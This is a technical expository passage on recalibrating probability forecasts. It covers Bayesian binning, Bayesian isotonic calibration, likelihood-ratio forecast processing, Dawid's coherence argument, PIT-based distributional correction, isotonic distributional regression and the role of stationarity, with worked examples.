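### Averaging over many binnings

A two-parameter map may have the wrong shape. Histogram binning has no fixed shape, but the user must choose the number of bins. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), which tries many different bin counts and averages the results.

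Each candidate M sorts the N calibration cases into B bins of equal size. Let bin b contain N_b cases, of which m_b are events and n_b non-events. The unknown event frequency in the bin gets a Beta(α_b, β_b) prior with

α_b = (N′/B) p_b and β_b = (N′/B)(1 − p_b),

where p_b is the midpoint of the bin and N′ is the total number of imaginary cases, which the method sets to 2. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes after averaging over all the frequencies the bins might have:

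P(D | M) = ∏_b [Γ(N′/B) / Γ(N_b + N′/B)] · [Γ(m_b + α_b) / Γ(α_b)] · [Γ(n_b + β_b) / Γ(β_b)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. All candidates start with equal prior probability, so each one's weight is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum over all candidates. The corrected forecast is

m(p) = Σᵢ weight(Mᵢ) × (smoothed event frequency in the bin of Mᵢ that contains p).

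Splitting one bin into two always fits the data at least as well, but it doesn't always get more weight, because the two-bin model spreads its probability over more patterns of outcomes. Suppose there are 20 cases, and we compare one bin with two bins of ten, using a flat Beta(1, 1) prior for every bin. The factor for a bin simplifies to m_b! n_b!/(N_b + 1)!. If 2 of the 10 lower forecasts and 8 of the 10 higher ones came true, two bins have a marginal likelihood about 16 times that of one bin. The averaged forecast for the higher group is 74%, close to the 75% that two bins give. If the counts are 4 and 6 instead, one bin has the higher marginal likelihood, by a factor of 1.4, and the averaged forecast for the higher group is only 54%.

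With N′ = 2, BBQ hardly changes each bin's observed frequency. If there are 20 bins, each gets a tenth of an imaginary case, so a bin centred on 80% with 5 events in 10 cases moves only from 50% to 50.3%. The method's stability comes almost entirely from averaging over coarse and fine binnings.

In the earlier version of the method, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, averaged over every way of cutting the sorted forecasts into bins of equal or unequal size. There are 2^(N−1) ways, or about 10^180 for 600 cases. Because the score of a binning is a product with one factor per bin, a program can reuse partial results instead of listing every binning. The work per forecast still grows with the square of N, so they computed the map in advance on a grid of forecasts. BBQ considers far fewer binnings, with between 1 and 100 bins for 1,000 cases.

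BBQ does not require the recalibrated probability to rise with the original score. In one simulation, Naeini and colleagues applied a linear classifier to data that no straight line could separate, so higher scores did not mean likelier events. Isotonic regression raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.28 to 0.35, while BBQ cut it to 0.03 by reordering the cases. Mishra and colleagues would count that reordering as building a new model. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) offers a compromise by averaging near-isotonic maps, which can fall but are penalized wherever they do.

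BBQ's calibration map also has steps, though averaging makes them smaller. *Classification-augmented survival estimation (CASE)*, which forecasts survival after liver transplants, adds a term for the spread of scores within each bin so that patients in the same bin can get different probabilities.

### Averaging over non-decreasing maps

Isotonic regression picks the single most likely non-decreasing map, while Bayesian isotonic calibration averages over many such maps. If there are two cases and the event happened only in the one with the higher forecast, isotonic regression gives them probabilities of 0% and 100%. For the Bayesian version, suppose that all pairs of true probabilities p₁ ≤ p₂ are equally plausible beforehand. Each pair is then weighted by the probability it assigns to the observed outcomes, (1 − p₁)p₂, and the weighted averages are 28% and 72%. If the event happened only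 in the case with the lower forecast, isotonic regression gives both cases 50%, while the Bayesian average gives 40% and 60%. In this example, averaging avoids unjustified certainty and keeps the two forecasts distinct.

Allikivi and Kull (2019), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Isotonic Calibration*, extended this idea to whole calibration sets, with a prior over non-decreasing maps made of straight segments. They also tried label smoothing, which takes less computation and reduces overconfidence by replacing the outcomes 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range. It improved isotonic regression in more than 90% of the cases they studied. But it also moved forecasts that were already too cautious further from 0 and 1, and the map stayed jagged.

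For more than a few cases, the average has no simple formula, so the method draws random maps. Riis (2019), in *Bayesi isotoonilise kalibreerimise algoritm ja selle optimeerimine*, a thesis that Kull supervised, sets out the steps:

1. Pick one of the n calibration cases at random and give it a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Repeat for the cases to its left, drawing below that value, and for those to its right, drawing above it, until every case has a probability.
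3. Compute the likelihood of the map, which is the product of pᵢ over the events and 1 − pᵢ over the non-events.
4. After drawing many maps, average them with their likelihoods as weights.

Sorting n uniform random numbers would nearly always give a map close to a straight diagonal line when there are many cases. Picking one case first instead lets the map pass through any point. However, the procedure uses only the order of the forecasts, so unlike the logistic priors, it is not centred on the stated probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 5% gets the same prior as one who uses the whole scale.

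Most random maps fit a large calibration set very poorly, so a few of them get almost all the weight. Riis reports that the original program became slow and unstable above 3,000 cases. Riis's version limits each draw so that its likelihood can't fall far below that of the isotonic fit, and adjusts the weights to compensate. On simulated data, its log score was 0.512 with 100 cases, against 1.464 for isotonic regression, and 0.474 with 10,000 cases, against 0.482. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) replaces the non-decreasing maps with a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves.

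### What the uncertainty is worth

Estimates of the calibration map's uncertainty are most useful when errors in one direction do much more harm than errors in the other. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, imagine a self-driving car that chooses its speed from the probability that the road is clear. Suppose the true probability is 98%, and driving at speed x gains x if the road is clear and loses x² if it is not. The best speed has an expected gain of 12.0. If the car uses an estimate of 97%, it drives more slowly and its expected gain is 10.6. If it uses 99%, it drives twice as fast as it should and has an expected loss of 0.5. Such a user would prefer a low estimate from the posterior to the posterior average.

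The posterior depends on the prior, though, and nobody knows the right one. For the isotonic block in the earlier example, with two events in three cases, a flat prior gives a 95% interval from 19% to 93%, while a prior worth ten cases and centred on 60% gives one from 35% to 85%. For this reason Allikivi and colleagues prefer classical Clopper–Pearson intervals, which need no prior and guarantee a minimum coverage. They also warn that a single lower bound for a whole block may be too high for its lowest forecasts, because the true frequency may rise across the block.

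### The stated probability as evidence

Another Bayesian approach treats the forecast as evidence. Dawid refers readers who want to use someone else's forecasts to two articles that take this view, one by Morris (1974) and one by Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1979). The hydrologist Roman Krzysztofowicz later used the same principle to build "forecast processors" for weather and river forecasts.

Let f₁(q) be the density of the stated forecast q among past events and f₀(q) its density among non-events. Bayes' theorem then gives

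posterior odds = prior odds × f₁(q)/f₀(q).

Suppose a forecaster says 80% before 30% of events and before 10% of non-events. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3, so if the event has even prior odds, a forecast of 80% raises its probability to 75%. If the event usually happens only 10% of the time, the same forecast raises it to 25%. The calculation treats "80%" only as a label, so any other label used on the same occasions would give the same result.

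When the prior odds match the base rate in the calibration set, the result is exactly the ideal recalibration map, P(event | q). *Beta calibration* explains that isotonic regression also works this way, because each of its blocks has a likelihood ratio. In the eight-case example, one block held 2 of the 4 events and 1 of the 4 non-events, a ratio of 2. The prior odds were even, so the posterior probability is 2/3, which is the fitted value.

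Particular densities lead to familiar maps. If the logits of the forecasts follow normal distributions with means μ₁ among events and μ₀ among non-events, and the same variance σ², then

log [f₁/f₀] = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) · (logit q − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2).

This is a straight line in logit q, so the result is Platt scaling with slope b = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ². With means of +1 and −1, a standard deviation of 1 gives a slope of 2, the mark of an underconfident forecaster, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a slope of 0.5, the mark of an overconfident one. If f₁ and f₀ are Beta densities instead, the map is

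logit m(q) = c + a log q − b log(1 − q).

This is beta calibration, which has three parameters and reduces to Platt scaling when a = b.

Writing the map this way separates the information in the forecast from how common the event is, so a user can keep the likelihood ratio in a new population and change only the prior odds. The online calculator for MODY did this with tables. Its designers sorted the original model's forecasts into bands and computed how much more often patients with MODY scored above the lower edge of each band than patients without it. Cardoso and colleagues recomputed the table for all insulin-treated patients and for those whose blood tests already pointed to MODY. The ratios below are calculated from their figures.

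| Original forecast | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 0.6% | Base rate 7.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| 40–50% | 7 | 4.2% | 36.6% |
| 80–90% | 20 | 10.9% | 61.6% |
| 90–100% | 138 | 45.4% | 91.6% |

Everyone scores above 0%, so the lowest band has a ratio of 1 and no patient can get a probability below the base rate. The ratio of 138 for scores above 90% means that at most 2 of the 278 patients with type 1 diabetes scored that high, so this ratio is based on very few people. In the general population, these tables overestimated the risk and gave very uncertain results at the high end.

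A simpler correction shifts every forecast's log odds by the difference between the two populations' log base-rate odds, which was −4.66 here. Bayesian logistic recalibration estimated a similar intercept, −4.39, from the seven cases, and its slope of 0.96 was close to the 1 that the shift assumes. The shift requires only the new base rate, not new outcomes, but it assumes that the likelihood ratios are the same in both populations. Cardoso and colleagues constructed an example in which the ratios differed. The shifted forecasts were badly calibrated, while logistic recalibration still worked because it could also change the slope.

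*A nonparametric Bayesian method of translating machine learning scores to probabilities* applies the same principle in medicine without assuming a shape for the densities. The method compares a new patient's score directly to the scores of past patients with and without the condition.

### Can Bayesians recalibrate themselves?

All these methods correct someone else's forecasts. Dawid's objection to recalibrating one's own rests on a 1982 theorem about a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets the forecaster considers fair is certain to lose. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing all earlier outcomes. Someone picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows before the outcome, such as all days with forecasts near 30% or all days after a wet one. According to the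 theorem, if the test set is infinite, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will converge.

The proof treats forecast errors as winnings in a fair game. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the error y − p on any day has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened before. The proof divides the error on the k-th test day by k and keeps a running total. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of this total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24. The running total in a fair game converges to a finite value if its variance stays bounded, and a standard lemma then shows that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

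Suppose a forecaster states the median of tomorrow's temperature every day, and the temperature exceeds the stated median on 80 days out of 100. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day was a fair coin toss, so the chance of 80 or more was below one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster must treat the record as bad luck and give even odds again that the temperature will exceed the stated median on day 101.

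This argument depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, concluded that someone who knows all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but someone without feedback expects it only if the events seem independent. A person who answers 100 quiz questions before seeing any answers can therefore learn from the first results and correct the remaining forecasts without contradicting themselves.

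In a published comment on Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but was not alarmed by it. A coherent forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible record, including a bad one, so there is nothing to correct afterwards. Kadane added that no human could make such a plan, and that no finite record can contradict a belief about the infinite long run. This suggests that forecasters can learn from their mistakes and stay coherent if they treat their first hunch as the evidence q, use a prior that allows for bias, and report only the posterior. The theorem rules out correcting that posterior again, but it doesn't rule out correcting the hunch.

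A forecaster who does this can still be miscalibrated. Dawid had wondered whether some coherent way of forecasting could stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Any such method fails if the true chance of rain always differs from the forecast. For example, the true chance could be 50 points higher than every forecast below 50% and 50 points lower than the rest.

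Dawid replied to a related result that every coherent forecaster gives these hostile weather sequences a total probability of zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, countered that they are the normal case in the topological sense. The argument imagines two players taking turns to extend a record of snowy and snowless days. Whatever the first player does, the second can always add enough days, each chosen to go against the forecast, to push the average error to at least 25 points on either the high forecasts or the low ones. Belot concludes that Bayesian theory requires forecasters to be certain of succeeding at a task where success is rare. But by the same topological standard, the typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads, so being typical in this sense is a poor guide to what forecasters will encounter.

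*The calibration question* (1984) goes further and argues that long-run frequency is irrelevant to the probability of any single event. It proposes a definition of calibration that every coherent set of opinions satisfies. This removes the paradox, but it also means that calibration can no longer be used to check a forecaster.

Dawid's own practical answer was that forecasters should treat their probabilities as provisional, as they would a statistical system, and modify or replace them when the forecasts perform badly. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he still holds that a failed calibration test discredits the forecaster's whole system of probabilities.

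Correcting every event with the same map can also make the probabilities incoherent. Suppose someone gives each of four horses a 25% chance of winning a race, and the map raises 25% to 30%. The corrected chances then add up to 120%. In *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) proved that with n equally likely outcomes, the map must leave 1/n unchanged for the corrected probabilities to stay coherent. The chance that one of k of those outcomes occurs is k/n, so the map must leave k/n unchanged too. The only map that keeps coherent probabilities coherent is therefore one that makes no correction.

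One solution is to let the map depend on the event. A user who lowers the probability of rain from 80% to 70% must raise the probability of no rain from 20% to 30%, and logistic recalibration does this if the sign of the intercept a is reversed for "no rain". Another solution is to accept that people's stated numbers were never coherent probabilities. Kadane and Fischhoff think this is often true, which makes them wary of recalibrating people's forecasts at all. People tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones, so a map learned from a hard quiz would shift the probabilities for an easy one in the wrong direction.

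## How are forecasts of quantities recalibrated?

Many forecasts give a distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or the time until a program next fails, instead of a probability for one event. The usual correction is again a map from stated probabilities to corrected ones. We estimate this map from one number per past forecast, the probability integral transform (PIT).

### The probability integral transform

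The forecast is a distribution function F with density f, where F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most x. If the outcome is y, the probability integral transform (PIT) is F(y). For example, if a forecaster gives tomorrow's temperature a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the temperature turns out to be 23, the outcome is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the PIT is 0.93.

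A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, the PIT is below 0.1 exactly when the outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, which should happen 10% of the time. The histogram of past PIT values should therefore be flat, and if it isn't, its shape shows what is wrong with the forecasts. The table compares four forecasters who always forecast a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

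| What the outcomes do | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the forecasts | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Have a standard deviation of 2 (forecasts too narrow) | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Have a standard deviation of 0.5 (forecasts too wide) | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Average 1 degree less than forecast (forecasts too high) | 39% | 12% | 1% |

Forecasts that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram of PIT values, forecasts that are too wide give a hump, and forecasts that are too high pile the values up near 0. The same shape can have more than one cause. If temperature forecasts are 1 degree too high all summer and 1 degree too low all winter, the histogram can also be U-shaped, with 20% of the values below 0.1 and 20% above 0.9, even though each forecast has the right width.

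### Correcting the distribution

Let G be the distribution function of the PIT values, so that G(u) is the frequency with which the PIT is at most u. When a forecast gives a probability of u to values up to some y, outcomes that low happen with frequency G(u). The corrected forecast replaces the first number with the second:

F₁(y) = G(F(y)).

By the chain rule, the corrected density is

f₁(y) = g(F(y)) f(y), where g is the density of the PIT values.

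The correction raises the density where past PIT values were common and lowers it where they were rare. The PIT of the corrected forecast is G(F(Y)), where Y is the outcome, and it is uniform because

P(G(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ G⁻¹(u)) = G(G⁻¹(u)) = u.

For the forecaster whose distributions are too narrow by a factor of 2, G(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This forecaster's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 67% of the time. If the stated mean is μ, then F(y) = Φ(y − μ), and the corrected forecast is G(F(y)) = Φ((y − μ)/2), a normal distribution with the same mean and the correct standard deviation of 2.

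The correction is sometimes incomplete because it applies the same G to every forecast. For the forecaster who forecasts too high in summer and too low in winter, it widens all the distributions but doesn't remove the seasonal errors.

### What the correction is worth

For a quantity, the log score is based on the density the forecast gave to the outcome. If the outcome is y, the correction improves the log score by

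log f₁(y) − log f(y) = log g(F(y)).

Since the PIT values have density g, the average gain is

∫₀¹ g(u) log g(u) du.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the PIT values are uniform and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and a gain of one bit doubles the geometric mean of the density given to the outcome. In the table, the correction gains 1.16 bits when forecasts are too narrow, 0.46 when they are too wide and 0.72 when they are too high.

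In practice we only have an estimate ĝ, and the average gain becomes

∫ g log ĝ du = ∫ g log g du − ∫ g log(g/ĝ) du.

The last term is the loss from estimation error, which is never negative. Correcting an already calibrated forecaster therefore makes the log score worse on average, unless the estimate is exactly uniform.

### From software failures to neural networks

The correction goes back at least to the 1980s and the study of software reliability. Engineers wanted to forecast the time until a program's next failure from the times between earlier ones, while programmers were removing the faults. None of the many models was accurate for every program, and for some programs all of them were wrong. Brocklehurst (1995), in *Software Reliability Prediction*, credits the remedy to a 1984 article by Littlewood and Keiller, and a 1990 article by Brocklehurst and others developed it. They plotted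 the distribution function of a model's past PIT values, which they called the u-plot, and applied it to the distribution function of the next forecast. A u-plot above the diagonal meant that failures had tended to come sooner than the model forecast.

Brocklehurst tested this on simulated data, so the true distributions were known. Each of five models generated 100 failure histories, which the other four then forecast. The u-plot showed a statistically significant error in 43% of cases, and in those cases the corrected median for the last forecast was closer to the truth than the original median 91% of the time. Over all cases, it was closer 70% of the time.

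The test also covered a shortcut that fits the model once to the whole history and computes the PIT values of the past failures from that fit. These values come from outcomes the model was fitted to, and the model looked significantly wrong in only 5% of cases. Corrections based on them moved the median closer to the truth only 44% of the time, which is worse than leaving the forecasts alone.

Even the good corrections did badly on the log score, beating the original forecasts in just 0.2% of cases. The cause was the estimate of G, a chain of straight segments through the past PIT values. Such a chain can be close to the true G while its slope, the estimate of g, varies sharply. In one history, the slope at the observed PIT values ranged from 0.13 to 6.3. All 62 corrected distributions were closer to the truth than the originals, yet the original forecasts gave the observed data a likelihood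 about 250,000 times higher. Smoothing G with a cubic spline solved the problem, and on real failure data the smoothed correction often improved the log score greatly.

In economics, Diebold, Hahn and Tay proposed the same correction in 1999 for forecasts of financial quantities. Their version requires the PIT values to be i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019, *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*). This condition is met, for example, if a forecaster gets the mean and standard deviation right every day but always uses a normal curve where the true curve has fatter tails.

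Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended the correction to neural networks. They pair each past PIT value with the fraction of PIT values at or below it, then fit a non-decreasing curve to the pairs by isotonic regression. For instance, if 30 of 100 past PIT values were at most 0.1, the curve maps 0.1 to 0.3. Because the fractions already rise with the PIT values, there are no violations to pool, and isotonic regression reproduces the fractions without smoothing them. The estimate of g is therefore as rough as the one in the software studies. Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a separate calibration set and say the method gives calibrated forecasts with enough i.i.d. data.

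### A Bayesian estimate of the PIT density

Graziani and colleagues estimate g with a Gaussian process, which also estimates how much the correction will help. The method has five steps:

1. Sort the N past PIT values into B bins. Let bin b be centred at u_b, cover a share w_b of the interval from 0 to 1, and contain n_b values. Each bin should hold at least five to ten.
2. Treat log(n_b/w_b) as a noisy measurement of the log density at u_b, with a variance of 1/n_b. If a bin has 9 values where a uniform distribution would give 5, the log density there is 0.59 above uniform, give or take 0.33.
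3. Give the log density a Gaussian process prior with a constant mean l₀ and a covariance K(u, v) that shrinks as u and v move apart, so that nearby bins inform each other. Choose l₀ and the settings of K to make the observed counts as likely as possible.
4. Compute the posterior mean λ and covariance C of the log density. Let h be the vector of measurements, k(u) the vector of covariances between u and the bin centres, Q the matrix of covariances among the centres, and D the diagonal matrix of the variances 1/n_b. Then

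   λ(u) = l₀ + k(u)ᵀ(Q + D)⁻¹(h − l₀),

   C(u, v) = K(u, v) − k(u)ᵀ(Q + D)⁻¹k(v).

5. Set ĝ(u) proportional to exp(λ(u) + C(u, u)/2), scaled so that it integrates to 1. This is the posterior average of the density.

Working with the log density keeps ĝ positive and makes the normal approximation in step 2 accurate for small counts. Graziani and colleagues found that the approximation was better for the log density with 10 values per bin than for the density itself with 40.

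Before any new outcome arrives, the posterior gives an expected gain in log score, ∫ ĝ log₂ ĝ du, and a variance for it:

∬ [ĝ log₂ ĝ](u) [ĝ log₂ ĝ](v) (exp C(u, v) − 1) du dv.

The ratio of the expected gain to its standard deviation measures how sure a user can be that the correction will help, and it grows roughly as √N. The accuracy of these figures depends on the model used to compute them. Graziani and colleagues prove that the expected gain is never negative, but they point out that the proof holds for any posterior, even a badly wrong one. The real gain can be negative if ĝ is far from g.

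They also show that the correction can help even when the PIT values are not i.i.d. Weather errors, for instance, come in runs, so one high PIT value tends to follow another. The average gain still depends only on how often each PIT value occurs over the long run, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent. The argument does require approximate stationarity, meaning that future PIT values must have roughly the same long-run distribution as past ones.

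Independence still matters for the fitting. A run of 20 similar errors contains less information than 20 independent ones, so step 2 would overstate its precision if it treated them as independent. Graziani and colleagues therefore thin the calibration set, for example by keeping only every fifth value, so that the remaining values are closer to independent. With a short record, thinning may leave too few values.

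They tested the method on an electronic circuit whose voltage varies chaotically. A statistical model forecast the voltage 0.8 milliseconds ahead from 2,048 starting points, with 127 simulations for each. The resulting distributions were too wide, and their PIT histogram had a clear hump. They fitted the correction on 566 of the forecasts, and the corrected PIT values for the other 1,482 were nearly uniform. The log score improved by about 0.6 bits on average, close to the gain the method had predicted, though the largest calibration sets gave somewhat larger gains than predicted. Someone betting with the corrected forecasts against odds set from the original ones would multiply their money by about 1.5 per round on average. The narrower corrected forecasts scored slightly better in most cases but lost as much as 2.3 bits when the outcome landed in a tail.

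The second, much harder test used forecasts of sea surface temperature in the part of the equatorial Pacific that meteorologists watch for El Niño, made 1 to 11 months ahead by five climate models. Graziani and colleagues used the first 36 of 430 monthly forecasts to turn the models' output into distributions. The remaining 394 were too warm, and their PIT values were correlated over 15 months or more. Keeping only every 15th value would have left about 26, so they compromised on every fifth. That gave 64 values for fitting and left the last 74 months for testing. The correction gained between 0.2 and 0.6 bits, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made.

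The 64 values span about 27 years, during which the climate warmed. Graziani and colleagues suggest that a forecasting system's errors may be more stable than the climate it forecasts, in which case old errors remain a useful guide. The evidence for this is thin because errors persist for more than a year, so 74 consecutive months amount to perhaps five independent tests.

### Isotonic distributional regression

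Applying the same correction G to every forecast cannot fix errors that depend on the forecast. Isotonic distributional regression lets the correction vary with the forecast, which can be a single number, such as 3 mm of rain. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2021), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, assume only that a higher forecast never makes high outcomes less likely. For each threshold z, they run ordinary isotonic regression on the event that the outcome is at most z, requiring that its probability never increase as the forecast rises. The fitted probabilities for all thresholds together give a distribution for each forecast.

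Suppose that forecasts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm preceded 0, 3, 2 and 5 mm of rain.

| Forecast | At most 0 mm | At most 2 mm | At most 3 mm | At most 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 mm | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 mm | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The higher of the two middle forecasts was followed by the lower outcome, so the method pools the two outcomes and gives both forecasts equal chances of 2 mm and 3 mm. The lowest and highest forecasts become falsely certain, as they do for single events.

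The fit has the lowest possible continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on the calibration set among all the distributions that respect the ordering. The CRPS is a proper score for distributions, and it adds up the Brier score over every threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Isotonic regression minimises the Brier score at each threshold, so it minimises the total. Henzi and colleagues prove that the same fit is also optimal for a broad class of other proper scores. The log score is not among them, because the fitted distributions put all their probability on values that have already occurred and have no density in between. On the calibration set, the fit is calibrated at every threshold, so that when it gives 30% to rain of at most 2 mm, that happens 30% of the time. In a test on rainfall forecasts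 from the European weather centre, it did about as well as methods designed for rain.

*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to new cases in the way that Venn–Abers prediction extends isotonic regression. The new forecast is added to the calibration set with every possible outcome in turn, and the method is refitted each time, which gives a band between a lower and an upper distribution function. In the example, when the new forecast is 2.5 mm, the probability of at most 2 mm of rain is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the order of the cases carries no information, the band is guaranteed to contain a calibrated forecast, though again the method does not identify which one. The band is wide where the calibration set has few similar forecasts, so its width shows how uncertain the correction is. On European temperatures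 and the length of stays in Swiss intensive care units, this version outperformed earlier methods that give bands with a guarantee.

Without the band, the method has a flaw on new data that went unnoticed for years. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, fitted it to global wind speed forecasts and found that the PIT values for the test year clustered at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 3/4. Two million simulated PIT values showed the same pattern. This happens because each fitted probability is a fraction of the cases in a block, as in the counting argument of Rossellini and colleagues. Half of all block sizes can produce 1/2 but only a third can produce 1/3, so a fraction's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its denominator.

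Earlier studies had reported well-calibrated forecasts because they drew PIT histograms with 10 to 20 bins, which hide the spikes that are obvious with 100 bins. Spreading each jump in the distribution function into a small normal curve removed the spikes and hardly changed the CRPS (from 0.4397 to 0.4395 for wind speed), but it distorted the histogram elsewhere. Joining the steps with straight lines left a roughly flat histogram in the simulation, except for clusters at 0 and 1. For most users the spikes matter little, since the probabilities of wide ranges of outcomes stay nearly right.

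### Calibration for extreme outcomes

A PIT histogram can be flat even when the forecasts have serious errors about rare outcomes, because those outcomes contribute so few of the values. German electricity prices, for example, can fall below zero when supply exceeds demand. This happened in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020, so a forecast could be badly wrong about negative prices and still look calibrated overall.

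Picking out the PIT values of the negative prices does not give a fair check. Low outcomes tend to have low PIT values even when the forecasts are perfect. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, instead use the forecast distribution within the range of interest. For a range from a to b, it is

(F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

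A forecast is called calibrated on a range if it passes two tests. For outcomes that fall in the range, the PIT values computed from the forecast distribution restricted to that range must be uniform. The average probability forecast for the range must also match how often outcomes fall there.

Their recalibration method divides the outcomes into ranges and applies the G(F(y)) correction separately in each. It then rescales the probabilities of the ranges to match the observed frequencies and joins the pieces into one distribution. They tested it on a neural network's day-ahead forecasts of German hourly prices for 2019 and 2020, refitting the corrections every week on the previous 182 days. They compared it with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues and with a 2022 method by Kuleshov and Deshpande that lets the correction depend on the forecast. The calibration errors in the table are squared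 gaps between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform distribution.

| Recalibration method | CRPS (euros per MWh) | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Separate correction for each range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |

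The original forecasts assigned roughly the right probability to negative prices but put them too far below zero. A single correction for all prices left this error unchanged, while the separate corrections removed most of it.

Every method made the CRPS slightly worse. The original forecasts were already close to calibrated overall, so the corrections could improve them little and still added estimation error. Wessel and Allen consider the loss acceptable for users who care most about the rare outcomes. Users who care equally about all prices would have done better with the original forecasts.

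## Why do these methods assume stationary data?

All the methods so far learn a forecaster's errors from old cases and correct new forecasts as if the errors had stayed the same. To see what this requires, give the recalibration map a time index:

m_t(p) = P(event at time t | stated forecast p).

Offline recalibration does not estimate the map for any particular time. With a large calibration set, it comes close to an average of past maps,

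m̄(p) = Σ_t w_t(p) m_t(p),

where w_t(p) is the share of the past forecasts of p that the forecaster made at time t. The user then applies m̄ at a later time T, when the right map is m_T.

Suppose a forecaster's 80% forecasts came true 70% of the time in one year and 50% in the next, with the same number of forecasts each year. A correction based on both years changes 80% to 60%. If the frequency stays at 50% in the third year, the corrected forecast is 10 points too high, and more cases from the first two years would not change that. It is still better than the original forecast, because its calibration error adds 0.01 to the Brier score, while that of the 80% forecast adds 0.09. The correction becomes harmful only if the frequency rises above 70%, halfway between 60% and 80%. A correction can therefore help even when the data are not exactly stationary, but the methods' guarantees require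 stronger assumptions.

### Where the assumption enters

The isotonic theorem of Rossellini and colleagues takes the calibration cases and the new case as independent draws from one distribution. Their proof writes the expected calibration error (ECE) as

Σ P(A_j) |ȳ_j − μ(A_j)|,

where A_j is the range of forecasts in block j, P(A_j) is the chance that a new forecast falls in that range, ȳ_j is the block's observed frequency and μ(A_j) is the true one. The proof then shows that the observed frequencies approach the true ones as the calibration set grows. If the new case comes from a different distribution, with frequencies μ_T(A_j), the observed frequencies still approach the old values. Each block keeps an error of |μ(A_j) − μ_T(A_j)|, however many cases there are. Rossellini and colleagues give the example of a rain model calibrated on data from 2021 to 2025. The theorem covers its forecasts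 for 2026 only if the forecasts and the rain follow the same joint distribution as in those five years.

Venn–Abers prediction needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first deal makes another ace less likely. Exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any member of the pool, and the proof that one of the two probabilities is calibrated relies on this. If events have become more common since the calibration set closed, the new case is more likely to be an event than a random member of the pool is, so the proof no longer applies.

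For forecasts of quantities, the correction relies on the new probability integral transform (PIT) having the same distribution function G as the old ones. If its distribution function is now G_T, the corrected PIT falls at or below u with probability G_T(G⁻¹(u)), which equals u for every u only if G_T = G. Suppose a forecaster's distributions were half as wide as they should have been, and the forecaster then fixes the problem. The old correction gained 1.16 bits per forecast before the fix. After the fix, the same correction makes accurate distributions twice as wide as they should be and loses 0.46 bits per forecast.

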